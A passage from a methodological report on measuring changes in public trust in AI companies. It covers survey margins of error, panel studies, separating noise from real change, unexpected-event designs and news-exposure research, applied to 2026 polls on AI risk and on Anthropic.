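| Aged 18 to 29 | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 59% | 47% | −12 |
| Aged 65 and over | 61% | 59% | −2 |

Ageing explains only a small part of the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64. About a fifth of the people in that group in 2026 were under 50 in 2023, when people under 50 were less concerned. Replacing a fifth of a group at 59% with people at 48% lowers the total by only about 2 points.

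### Trust in businesses that use AI

The Bentley-Gallup survey has a shorter series that is closer to the subject, because it asks how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Combining its reports gives four results:

| Year | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" | Margin of error for results near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 1.8 points |
| 2024 | 23% | 2.1 points |
| 2025 | 31% | 2.8 points |
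| 2026 | 27% | About 2.7 points (estimated) |

The question's wording appears stable, except that it begins with "In general" in Bentley-Gallup (2025) but not in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026). The later report may only have abbreviated the question, and the difference is unlikely to matter.

To judge the fall from 31% to 27%, readers need the margin of error of the change. This is larger than the margin for either year, because chance can affect both results:

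margin of the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

In 2025, 3,007 adults took part. The published margin of 2.8 points includes the design effect, which is the precision that a survey loses through weighting and its sampling method. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of only 1.8 points. Margins also shrink as results move away from 50%, so the margin for a result of 31% is about 2.6 points. Gallup's *Bentley University Research Hub* (2026) gives a sample of 3,270 for 2026. If the design effect was the same as in 2025, the margin for a result of 27% is about 2.4 points. The margin of the change is then:

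√(2.6² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.5 points

Trust therefore fell by between 0.5 and 7.5 points. The 4-point fall is only just larger than its 3.5-point margin of error, and rounding makes it less certain. If the unrounded results were 30.6% and 27.4%, the fall would be 3.2 points, which is within the margin. The 8-point rise from 2024 to 2025 is much more certain, since its margin is about 3.1 points.

Among adults aged 18 to 29, Gallup reports a fall from 30% to 20%, but gives no sample size for this age group. With the same design effect, a 10-point fall exceeds its margin only if about 350 young adults or more took part each year:

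| Young adults in each survey | Margin of the 10-point change |
|---|---|
| 300 | 10.8 points |
| 400 | 9.3 points |
| 600 | 7.6 points |

Adults under 30 make up roughly a fifth of American adults, so a sample of 3,000 should include about 600 of them unless few young people responded. The fall is therefore probably real. However, Gallup singled out this age group because its fall was especially large, and the largest of several measured changes tends to overstate the real change. Even if trust had not changed in any of four age groups, there would be a nearly one in five chance that at least one group showed a statistically significant change.

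Two other results support this. The share of young adults with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%, and Pew found that concern among young adults rose from 47% to 55% between 2025 and 2026. Pew's result is stronger support because it comes from a separate sample.

Between 2023 and 2025, trust in businesses' use of AI rose by 10 points, while Pew's measure of concern about AI fell by only 2. People may have become used to companies using AI without feeling better about the technology. Pollsters therefore can't use concern about AI to measure changes in trust in AI companies.

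### A widening gap between the parties

The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, includes individual AI companies. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap was 12 points by 2026, according to the news site Axios. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, so the change does not simply reflect Republicans liking every AI company more.

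The gap alone doesn't show which party's score changed, so readers need each party's score in each year. Republicans' score for OpenAI could have risen by 11 points, Democrats' could have fallen by 11, or both could have moved by about half as much in opposite directions, which might have left the average for all Americans unchanged.

A change in a gap is also less precise than a change in a single score, because it depends on four results. If each party's score has a margin of 3 points in each year, then:

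margin of the change in the gap = √(3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = 6 points

The 11-point increase would be well outside this margin, but it would be within the margin if each score had a margin of 6 points. Axios does not give the sample sizes for the two parties.

Even a real increase could happen without anyone changing their opinion of OpenAI, because the poll groups people by their party at the time and some people change parties. For example, the gap would widen if voters who admired technology companies moved from the Democrats to the Republicans between 2024 and 2026. Axios suggests other explanations, including President Trump's support for AI, but comparing two years is not enough to distinguish between them.

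### When new people join the discussion

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how sentiment in tweets about ChatGPT changed as the people posting them changed. They collected 3.8 million tweets that 1.6 million users posted in the two months after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. An AI model classified each tweet as positive, neutral or negative, and agreed with a manual check 87% of the time. Overall, 31% were positive and 51% neutral.

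The discussion became more critical over time. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this mainly to sceptical people joining, rather than to early enthusiasts changing their minds. Users who joined later were less positive on average. People in jobs that need programming skills tended to join early, while people in jobs that need writing skills tended to join later and post fewer positive tweets.

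This evidence makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Comparing early and late joiners shows that the two groups differed, but not that the early joiners kept their opinions. A direct test would compare the same users' tweets from December and January. Twitter users also choose when to speak, unlike people selected for a good survey.

Surveys about AI companies can still have this problem if they leave out people who answer "don't know". Suppose that 26% of adults have an opinion of Anthropic, and 65% of those trust it. A year later, twice as many adults have an opinion, but only 45% of the newcomers trust the company. Trust among people with an opinion falls from 65% to 55%, although nobody has lost trust. As a share of all adults, trust rises from 17% to 29%. Pollsters should therefore publish both measures.

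### Attitudes before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023. Both surveys used the same survey company, definition of AI and main questions, which avoided several of the changes that often make years hard to compare. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, such as approving a loan, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share who wanted only humans to make such decisions rose from 18.0% to 25.5%.

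The wording and supplier stayed the same, so they can't explain these changes, but a shift in what respondents understood by "AI" might. Respondents read a definition with examples such as Siri, self-driving cars and facial recognition, but no chatbots. By the second survey, 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Someone who in 2022 pictured a statistical program approving loans may in 2023 have pictured a chatbot that makes things up. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that ideas of what counts as AI may have shifted despite their definition.

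"AI companies" can mean different things to respondents in different years. In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe gave OpenAI as an example of a non-profit, so respondents thinking of technology companies had little reason to include it. Pew Research Center (2025) found that the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, so many people now have more in mind when they answer the same question. Naming the companies makes what respondents are rating more consistent between years.

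The Swiss survey can't show whether ChatGPT caused the decline in acceptance, because much else happened in those 17 months. But Pew found a 14-point rise in concern within the same period, and two surveys with different questions in different countries are unlikely to share an accidental error.

#### A survey every day

Yearly surveys cannot show in which month opinion changed. Jones (2025), in *Americans' Support for AI Development*, built an automated system that surveyed 11 Americans every day through Prolific, an online research platform. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" from −3 to +3. By November 2024, the system had produced 214 daily results.

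Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 1.16 over the last 30. Jones found no clear trend, because the estimated daily increase was 0.0008 points with a 95% confidence interval that included zero (−0.0002 to 0.0019). Pew's results were also flat in 2024.

A daily series contains less information than the number of points on the chart suggests. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, a single day's average has a margin of about 0.9 points. Each 30-day average comes from about 330 answers, and the difference between two such averages has a margin of about 0.23, more than the observed difference of 0.17. (Jones gives much smaller margins of about 0.05 for each average, but these would require almost everyone to give nearly the same answer.)

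Jones also compares these results with his earlier weekly survey, in which average support was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7 in April 2022. He considers the two a close match, since both are mildly positive, but 4.48 equals 0.48 on the newer scale, about half the level in 2024. Support may have grown, but acquiescence could account for some of the difference, because the earlier survey asked people how much they opposed or supported AI, while the later one asked how much they agreed with a statement in its favour.

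### What a panel study adds

Because a panel study returns to the same people, it makes a change in the average easier to detect. If n people answer in each of two years, σ² is the variance of their answers (the square of the standard deviation), and the two samples are independent, then:

variance of the change = σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n

In a panel study, each person's two answers are correlated. People who gave high ratings last year tend to do so this year, and subtracting one year from the other removes these lasting differences between people. If ρ is the correlation between the two answers:

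variance of the change = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

When ρ is 0.6, the variance is 1 − 0.6 = 40% of its value for independent samples. The margin of error shrinks by less, to √0.4 ≈ 63%. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the results for 1,000 people are:

| | Independent samples | Panel with ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the change | 0.0125 | 0.005 |
| Margin of error of the change | 0.22 points | 0.14 points |

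To match the panel's precision, independent samples would need 2,500 people each year.

Bentley University's *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society 2024 Report* (2024) explains that Gallup draws its respondents from a longitudinal panel, so some people may have answered in both 2025 and 2026. If everyone had, and the correlation between their answers in the two years (ρ) were 0.6, the margin of error for the 4-point fall would be about 2.2 points instead of 3.5.

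A panel is less useful for estimating the average level of trust over both years, because asking the same people twice provides less information than asking twice as many people once. With ρ at 0.6, the variance of the two-year average is 60% higher than with independent samples.

#### What Danish respondents thought before using ChatGPT

A panel also shows what people thought before an event affected them. Danish researchers asked 5,899 people in spring 2022 and again in 2024 whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. The share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%.

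By 2024, about 20% of these people had used ChatGPT. Of those users, 62% had seen mainly benefits in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, compared with 35% of everyone else. With only a 2024 survey, researchers could have mistaken this older difference for an effect of using ChatGPT.

People who had been unsure in 2022 still differed by whether they went on to use ChatGPT. Of the 226 who did, 29% came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of the 2,010 who did not. Using ChatGPT may have persuaded some of them. But people who were becoming more interested in AI may also have been more likely to try it, and a panel study cannot rule that out.

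Among the studies in this section, the one that follows the same people does not ask about companies, and the one that names AI companies does not follow the same people:

| Study | Does it follow the same people? | Does it ask about AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | No, although its yearly samples come from one panel | No, about AI in daily life |
| Bentley-Gallup | No, although its yearly samples come from one panel | No, about businesses in general |
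| Axios Harris | No, it compares party averages | Yes, but about reputation |
| Rauchfleisch and colleagues | No, it compares early and late joiners | No, about ChatGPT |
| Baumann and colleagues | No | No, about decisions by AI |
| Jones | No | No, about AI development |
| Danish survey | Yes | No, about AI in healthcare |

### Telling a change of mind from noise

Panel studies can exaggerate how many people change their minds. Suppose that 27% of people trust AI companies and nobody's opinion changes, but everyone has a 10% chance of ticking the wrong answer in each survey. A person appears to change if exactly one of their two answers is wrong:

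2 × 10% × 90% = 18%

The survey would then show 9% of people losing trust and 9% gaining it. The total would stay the same, so researchers could not tell from it that all of these changes were noise.

Noise also makes extreme answers drift towards the average. If the average rating is 5 and the correlation between years is 0.8, people who gave a company 10 in the first year will give it about 9 in the second, even if their trust has not changed. A researcher who follows only the people who gave the highest ratings will therefore see an apparent loss of trust.

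Two surveys cannot separate noise from real change. A correlation of 0.6 could mean that the question is unreliable and trust is stable, or that the question is reliable and trust has changed. A third survey helps because noise and real change follow different patterns. Noise weakens every correlation equally, however far apart the surveys are. Real changes add up, so answers from the first and third surveys should be less alike than answers from neighbouring surveys. Under certain assumptions:

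reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) ÷ r₁₃

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second surveys, and the other symbols follow the same pattern. Two cases that look identical after two surveys turn out to be very different:

| | Only noise | Noise and real change |
|---|---|---|
| First and second surveys (r₁₂) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second and third surveys (r₂₃) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| First and third surveys (r₁₃) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
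| Reliability | 0.36 ÷ 0.60 = 0.60 | 0.36 ÷ 0.45 = 0.80 |
| Correlation of true trust between neighbouring surveys | 0.60 ÷ 0.60 = 1.00 | 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75 |

The method assumes that the question is equally reliable each time and that the noise in one survey is unrelated to the noise in the next. If people remember and repeat their earlier answers, the method will overstate reliability. It also assumes that someone's trust in the third survey depends on their trust in the second, and not separately on their trust in the first. This assumption fails if people react briefly to a scandal and then return to their old opinion. Researchers can test some of these assumptions with a fourth survey.

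### Dropout and repeated interviewing

People who leave a panel between surveys may differ from those who stay. Suppose that 30% of a 1,000-person panel trust AI companies in the first survey. Then 300 people drop out, of whom only 20% trusted the companies. The remaining 700 include 240 who trusted them, or 34%. Even if none of them changed their minds, comparing everyone in the first survey with everyone in the second would show a 4-point rise in trust.

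Researchers can avoid this false rise by comparing only the people who answered both times, but the result then describes those people rather than the public. The Danish study drew on an earlier health survey that had invited 90,854 people. Of these, 14% agreed to further contact, and 47% of those answered both surveys about AI. That left 5,899 people, about 6.5% of those invited, with an average age of about 65. The researchers weighted the results by age, sex, education and diabetes status but could not weight by interest in AI.

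Repeated interviews can also change the people who stay in a panel, an effect called panel conditioning. Someone who has just rated OpenAI may start to notice news about it and have a firmer opinion a year later than they otherwise would. "Don't know" answers would then decline faster in the panel than among the public.

Adding new people to each survey helps researchers check whether dropout or repeated interviewing has skewed the results. If 30% of returning members and 24% of new ones trust AI companies, either could explain the gap. The first survey helps to separate the two explanations because it shows how much the people who later dropped out had trusted the companies.

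Changes to the questionnaire can distort a trend even when a panel surveys the same people each time. In 2022, the Danish researchers classed people who had never heard of AI as "don't know" without asking for their opinion. In 2024, they offered two versions of "don't know" and later merged them. They also changed most of the other questions. Some people who appeared to become unsure may have been responding to the new options.

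Keeping some members and replacing others is a compromise. If f is the share of each sample that also took part the year before:

variance of the change = 2σ²(1 − fρ)/n

If half the people return and ρ is 0.6, the variance of the estimated change is 70% of its value for independent samples. This design is less precise than a full panel, but every survey includes new people, who have not been influenced by earlier interviews.

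## Finding out whether a news event changed people's trust

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Several polls then reported widespread concern about AI, but these results alone do not establish that the resignation caused it, because a poll taken after an event measures only what people thought afterwards. To measure the event's effect, researchers also have to estimate what people would have thought without it.

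The table lists six of these polls. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes one by the news outlet Politico. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers one by the Associated Press and NORC. Results for the other three come from the pollsters' own accounts: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

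| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in Landymore | Interviews in September, results on 16 September | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds said at least "moderate" |
| CBS News | Results on 18 September | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worry |
| The Economist and YouGov | Interviews on 18 to 21 September | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" to 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
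| Reuters/Ipsos, in International Business Times | Results on 22 September | Whether AI companies have done enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worried that they have not |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Results on 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Results on 30 September | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% have "a lot" or "some", 74% "not so much" or none |
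| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Results on 8 October | The pace of AI development | 64% said too fast |

Only Quinnipiac's second question measures trust, and it is about the leaders of AI companies rather than the companies. The two results of 73% match by coincidence, since one is about the companies' efforts and the other is about the survival of humanity. Politico published its results eight days after Coxon resigned, so some of its respondents may have answered before they could have heard about him.

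Another pollster's results cannot replace a missing earlier measurement. According to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71% said AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Comparing this with AP-NORC's 64% would suggest that people became less worried after the resignation.

Another pair of results suggests the opposite. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought that developing AI safely mattered more than keeping the United States ahead of other countries. In a Quinnipiac poll published eight days later, 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Differences in wording and samples can easily produce gaps of 7 or 8 points, which is enough to hide a modest effect of the resignation or create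 a false one.

### Questions asked both before and after the resignation

Two of the pollsters also published an earlier result for the same question:

| Question | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August | 39% in September | +3 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March | 53% in September | −2 |

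The changes are in opposite directions, and chance could explain both. With 1,000 respondents in each poll, the margin of error for either change would be about 4 points. The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll would exceed the margin of error only if at least about 2,000 people answered each month, or more if weighting made the results less precise.

Quinnipiac's question may also be a poor match for the event. Coxon warned about human extinction, and someone could take that warning seriously but still expect AI to help in daily life. Neither question is about trust in AI companies, so trust could have fallen sharply without affecting either result.

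The estimated effect also depends on what researchers assume would have happened without the event. Quinnipiac University found that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, or about 1 point a month. At that pace, it would have reached about 61% by the end of September. The actual result of 53% is 2 points below the March level and 8 points below the trend. Neither comparison suggests that the resignation made people more pessimistic, but they give different estimates of the change. Gallup also found in May 2026 that attitudes towards AI had cooled after two years of improvement, so researchers have little reason to assume that opinion was stable before September.

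Changes over longer periods are even harder to connect to one event. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Coxon's resignation was one of many news stories about AI in those years.

Some surveys ended shortly before the resignation and could serve as a baseline. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes the National AI Opinion Monitor, which tracks trust in AI and finished its latest round of interviews on 1 August. Researchers could repeat its questions to measure how trust has changed since the summer, but they would still have to separate the effect of the resignation from the effects of other events in that period.

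### Comparing people interviewed just before and just after

A survey that is already under way when news breaks allows a much closer comparison. In *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (2020), the political scientists Jordi Muñoz, Albert Falcó-Gimeno and Enrique Hernández explain how to compare people who answered before the event with people who answered after it. Everyone gets the same questions from the same pollster, and only days or weeks separate the two groups. If a survey had run from 1 to 15 September, researchers could have compared answers from the first seven days with those from the last seven, leaving out 8 September, when some respondents had heard about Coxon and others had not.

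The design depends on two assumptions:

- **Ignorability:** the day on which people answered is unrelated to how much they would have trusted AI companies anyway.
- **Excludability:** the event is the only thing that changed between the two groups' interviews and could have affected their answers.

Ignorability often fails because late respondents differ from early ones. The keenest members of an online panel may answer within hours, while others need several reminders. Interviewers who visit homes find retired people more easily than people who work long hours, and they may finish one region before starting another. In a survey about AI, people who spend a lot of time online may answer first. They probably also use AI more, and people who use AI more tend to trust AI companies more. Trust would then appear to fall during the survey even without a news event.

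Amodei's essay is a problem for excludability. Someone who answered on 14 September could have heard about both the resignation and the essay, which may have had opposite effects on trust in Anthropic. Researchers could drop all interviews from the essay's publication onward, but that would leave only a few days of interviews. If they keep the later interviews, they should describe the result as the effect of the whole week's news.

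The timing of the event must also be a surprise. If people know that a court will rule on a company next Tuesday, they may change their opinion of it before the ruling.

#### A worked example

Suppose that 22% of people who answered before an event trust AI companies, compared with 17% of those who answered after it. The same survey ran a year earlier, when nothing important happened during the interviews, and late respondents then scored 2 points lower than early ones:

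| | Early respondents | Late respondents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 24% | 22% | −2 points |
| Year of the event | 22% | 17% | −5 points |
| Estimated effect of the event | | | −3 points |

The event therefore accounts for about 3 of the 5 points. This calculation assumes that early and late respondents would have differed by the same amount in both years.

The estimate is also very uncertain, because chance affects all four percentages. If 600 people answered early and 400 late in each year, the margin of error for the 3-point effect is about 7 points. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take nearly 6,000 respondents a year instead of 1,000. Using five ordinary years instead of one would give a better estimate of the usual difference, but would only reduce the margin to about 5.5 points.

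Not everyone hears the news. If 60% of late respondents had heard about the event, and it did not affect the others, then a 3-point drop among all late respondents means trust fell by about 5 points among those who had heard (3 ÷ 60%).

#### Checks on the assumptions

Researchers can't prove either assumption, but they can look for signs that one has failed:

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
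| Compare the age, education and AI use of early and late respondents | Different kinds of people answered after the event |
| Use only the days closest to the event | A gradual trend or later news caused the change |
| Repeat the analysis with a false date a week earlier | Trust was already falling |
| Analyse a question that the event should not affect, such as trust in the police | Late respondents are less trusting in general |
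| Compare the share of "don't know" answers and refusals | The event changed who was willing to give an opinion |
| Ask whether people have heard the news | The event never reached many respondents |

If late respondents are older than early ones, researchers can weight the two groups to match by age, but they can do this only for traits that the survey recorded. An event can also change who takes part. After a week of alarming news, worried people may be more likely to accept an invitation to a survey about AI.

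A comparison group that missed the news would help rule out other causes, and researchers sometimes use another country as that group. Britain would not have worked as a comparison in September because the same warnings were in the news there. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* introduces its results as a response to those warnings.

Daily tracking surveys avoid much of the problem with late respondents because they recruit new people in the same way every day, but they need large samples. Jones's survey of 11 people a day, described in the previous section, could detect only a large change. Morning Consult's brand tracking is more promising, with between 700 and 5,000 interviews a month for each brand. If those interviews were spread evenly over the month, the margin of error for a change from one week to the next in a result like Anthropic's 17% would be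 about 8 points for brands with 700 interviews and 3 points for those with 5,000.

### Polling on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In March 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense argued in public over how the military could use the company's AI. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In a YouGov poll on 6 to 9 March, 44% of Americans thought AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools, and 25% thought the military should be able to use the tools any way it wants.

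The poll does not show whether the dispute changed anyone's trust in Anthropic. It has no earlier result for comparison, and its question was about who should have the final say rather than about trust. Someone who distrusts the company may still prefer its restrictions because they distrust the military more. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,500 adults about military uses of AI a week later, but it used different questions, so the two polls cannot show a trend.

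Democrats favoured letting companies restrict military use (64% to 10%), while Republicans favoured unrestricted military use (47% to 24%). Opposite reactions to the dispute could therefore have cancelled out in the national average, so researchers studying a political event should estimate its effect on each party's supporters separately.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey that was under way during the dispute. It questioned 1,330 adults from 17 February to 20 March and repeated its main questions with 1,320 adults in June and July. Researchers could apply the unexpected-event design by comparing first-round answers from before and after the date when the dispute became widely known. If 900 people had answered by then and 430 answered later, the estimated change from a starting level of about 30% would have a margin of error of about 5 points.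 A dispute that builds up over days also has no clear dividing date, and anyone who heard about it before the chosen date would be in the wrong group.

A poll on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, similarly lacks an earlier result for comparison. Quinnipiac conducted it after warnings about rogue agents and found that 33% of people were more concerned about agents harming humanity, while 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm. The poll therefore can't show whether incidents involving OpenAI's agents changed anyone's mind.

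### Linking people's news to their change of opinion

If a panel study also records which news each person follows, researchers can test whether trust changed more among people who saw more coverage of an event.

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, did this with opinions of ChatGPT in the Netherlands. They analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023 and questioned a panel five times. In the first survey, people reported how many days a week they used each of 17 print and online news outlets. A language model classified each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. Each person then received a score for the four weeks before each survey:

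exposure = sum over all outlets of (days of use per week × number of articles × average tone)

Suppose someone reads a newspaper five days a week, and it publishes 10 articles about ChatGPT with an average tone of −0.2. That contributes 5 × 10 × −0.2 = −10 to their total. They also use a website two days a week, and it publishes 20 articles about ChatGPT with an average tone of +0.1, which contributes 2 × 20 × 0.1 = +4. Their total is −6, so their news about ChatGPT was negative overall.

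The news made people aware of ChatGPT but did not noticeably change what they thought of it. Among people who had not heard of ChatGPT by the previous survey, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of those with high exposure to the news (one standard deviation above average) would hear of it by the next one, compared with 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). But exposure had no significant effect on how much people expected ChatGPT to influence society, or on whether they expected it to make society better or worse.

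One of the estimates is precise enough to rule out more than a tiny effect. Dubèl and colleagues tested whether people who saw more strongly worded coverage, positive or negative, expected ChatGPT to have a larger influence on society. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of about 0.04. But this result depends on how well the study measured exposure. It assumed that people's reading habits stayed the same after the first survey, and that they saw the articles in the outlets they used. If those assumptions were wrong for some people, their exposure was mismeasured, and random errors of this kind pull an estimated effect towards zero.

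The tone of the news also showed no clear trend during those months. The study therefore tested ordinary coverage, and a dramatic event could have a larger effect. The study did not measure trust in OpenAI.

#### Why exposure is not random

People choose which news they read. Someone who is already worried about AI may read more about it, and so may someone who loves technology. If people who read a lot of AI news trust AI companies less than people who read little, the news may have lowered their trust, or they may have read more because they already distrusted the companies.

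Dubèl and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for each person's answer in the previous survey, and for their age, education, optimism about technology and use of other media. This largely removes the effect of lasting differences between people, but not of changes already under way. Suppose trust falls from 4.0 to 3.6 among heavy readers after an event, and from 5.0 to 4.8 among light readers, so that it drops 0.2 points more among heavy readers. If it had also dropped 0.2 points more among them between the two surveys before the event, the coverage probably didn't cause the extra drop.

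Dropout can distort the comparison too. The Dutch panel started with 2,216 people, and 1,128 took part in the fifth survey. After removing careless respondents and some others, the researchers ended with 750. If people with little interest in the news were more likely to leave, the event's effect on those who remained may differ from its effect on the public.

### Experiments that decide who reads the news

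People usually choose which news they read, but researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the news at random. Nikolova and Angrisani did this in spring 2024 with 1,491 members of an American probability panel (*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, 2025). Each participant read three short texts about scientific advances, one each on language, medicine and romantic relationships. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, all three texts were about AI. After each text, participants rated how much they agreed that they trusted the advance.

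| Subject | Text about AI | Text about other science | Trust in the AI advance, compared with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What the GPT models can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations lower |
| Medicine | Detecting cervical cancer from images | An experimental treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 lower |
| Relationships | Chatbots as romantic partners | Brain chemistry and romantic love | 1.22 lower |

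People who read about AI had less trust in what they read in all three subjects, and because people were randomly assigned to groups, chance differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain gaps this large. But the experiment does not show that reading about AI lowers trust, because everyone read something and no one rated their trust beforehand. The texts about AI could have raised trust in AI while the other texts left people with even more trust in science.

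The texts also differed in ways other than whether they involved AI. People might find a chatbot as a romantic partner sad or disturbing, while a finding about brain chemistry is less likely to bother them. That difference may explain part of the gap of 1.22 standard deviations. The gap was smaller in medicine, where the two texts were more alike because both described ways to help cancer patients. The experiment also measured trust in the advances, not in the companies behind them.

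Nikolova and Angrisani used people's feelings to help explain the gaps. Their four explanations covered part of the gaps, and they estimated that excitement accounted for about half of that part in medicine, while fear mattered most in language. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gaps themselves, because the researchers did not assign feelings at random. People also rated their trust before reporting fear or excitement, so distrust could have made them say they were afraid.

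To study Coxon's resignation, researchers could show half of a sample a report about it and the other half an unrelated story, then ask everyone how much they trust Anthropic. Any attention check should come before the story, for the reasons given in the section on samples.

The result would still differ from the effect of the real event for two reasons. Many people in the comparison group would already have heard the news, which would make the measured effect too small. Many other people never see a given story, so its average effect on the public is smaller than its effect on those who read it. If reading about a resignation lowers trust by 10 points, and 30% of the public read about it, national trust falls by 3 points.

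### Asking an audience before and after a talk

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a live event rather than a news event. In March 2026, people at a public event at Harvard University answered the same short survey before and after about an hour of talk and discussion on whether AI could wipe out humanity. Soares gave the talk, based on a book he had co-written, and Kestin led a conversation that included counterarguments.

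About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer. The rise was largest among those who knew least about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change in estimate |
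|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

The audience chose to attend and was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study can't show whether people who refuse to attend such a talk would reject its argument or have more room to change their minds.

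Matching people across the two surveys narrowed the sample further, because 40 of the 129 people who took the first survey had no matching second one. If some of them left early because the talk did not convince them, the rise among those who stayed overstates the talk's effect on the audience.

Asking again after an hour raises other problems. People remember their first answer and may guess what the organisers hope to find. They have also just spent an hour on one side's strongest reasons, which may not come to mind a month later. The survey was anonymous, which reduces social pressure but not the other influences. Kestin and Soares also waited until after the talk to ask how familiar people had already been with the arguments. Someone who found the arguments new and persuasive might have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, which could explain part of the pattern in the table.

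A comparison group would solve several of these problems. The organisers could have invited more people than the room could hold, chosen the audience by lottery and surveyed everyone a month later. The result would still apply only to people who wanted to attend.

### Telling trust apart from attention

News can change how much people think about AI without changing what they believe. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The 27% isn't comparable with Politico's two-thirds in September, because people can see a "moderate" chance of something they think is unlikely. Many voters therefore already held a belief like Coxon's months before he resigned, but gave it little weight.

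Greater attention alone can lower measured trust, because people judge a company on whatever comes to mind. In August that might be a helpful chatbot, and in mid-September it might be the risk of extinction. Their answers change even if they believed all along that the chatbot was helpful and the risk was real.

An experiment inside a survey can help to separate the two. Before the trust question, a random half of respondents read one sentence reminding them that some researchers think AI could cause human extinction. The pollster repeats this after the event, with these hypothetical results:

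| Share who trust AI companies | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 22% | 18% |
| After the event, if only attention changed | 18% | 18% |
| After the event, if opinions changed too | 15% | 15% |

If the news only makes people think about the risk, it has the same effect as the reminder, so trust falls among people who did not get the reminder and stays the same among those who did. A fall from 18% to 15% among people who got the reminder would mean that opinions had changed as well. The method assumes that the reminder makes people think about the risk equally strongly before and after the event.

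Pollsters could also use simpler questions, asking people to name the country's most important issues before mentioning AI, and asking how much they trust a company to do several specific tasks. If trust in the company to prevent disasters falls but trust in it to keep users' data secure does not, the event probably affected opinions about safety rather than general feelings about the company.

News about a little-known company can also raise both trust and distrust, because fewer people answer "don't know".

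### How long an effect lasts

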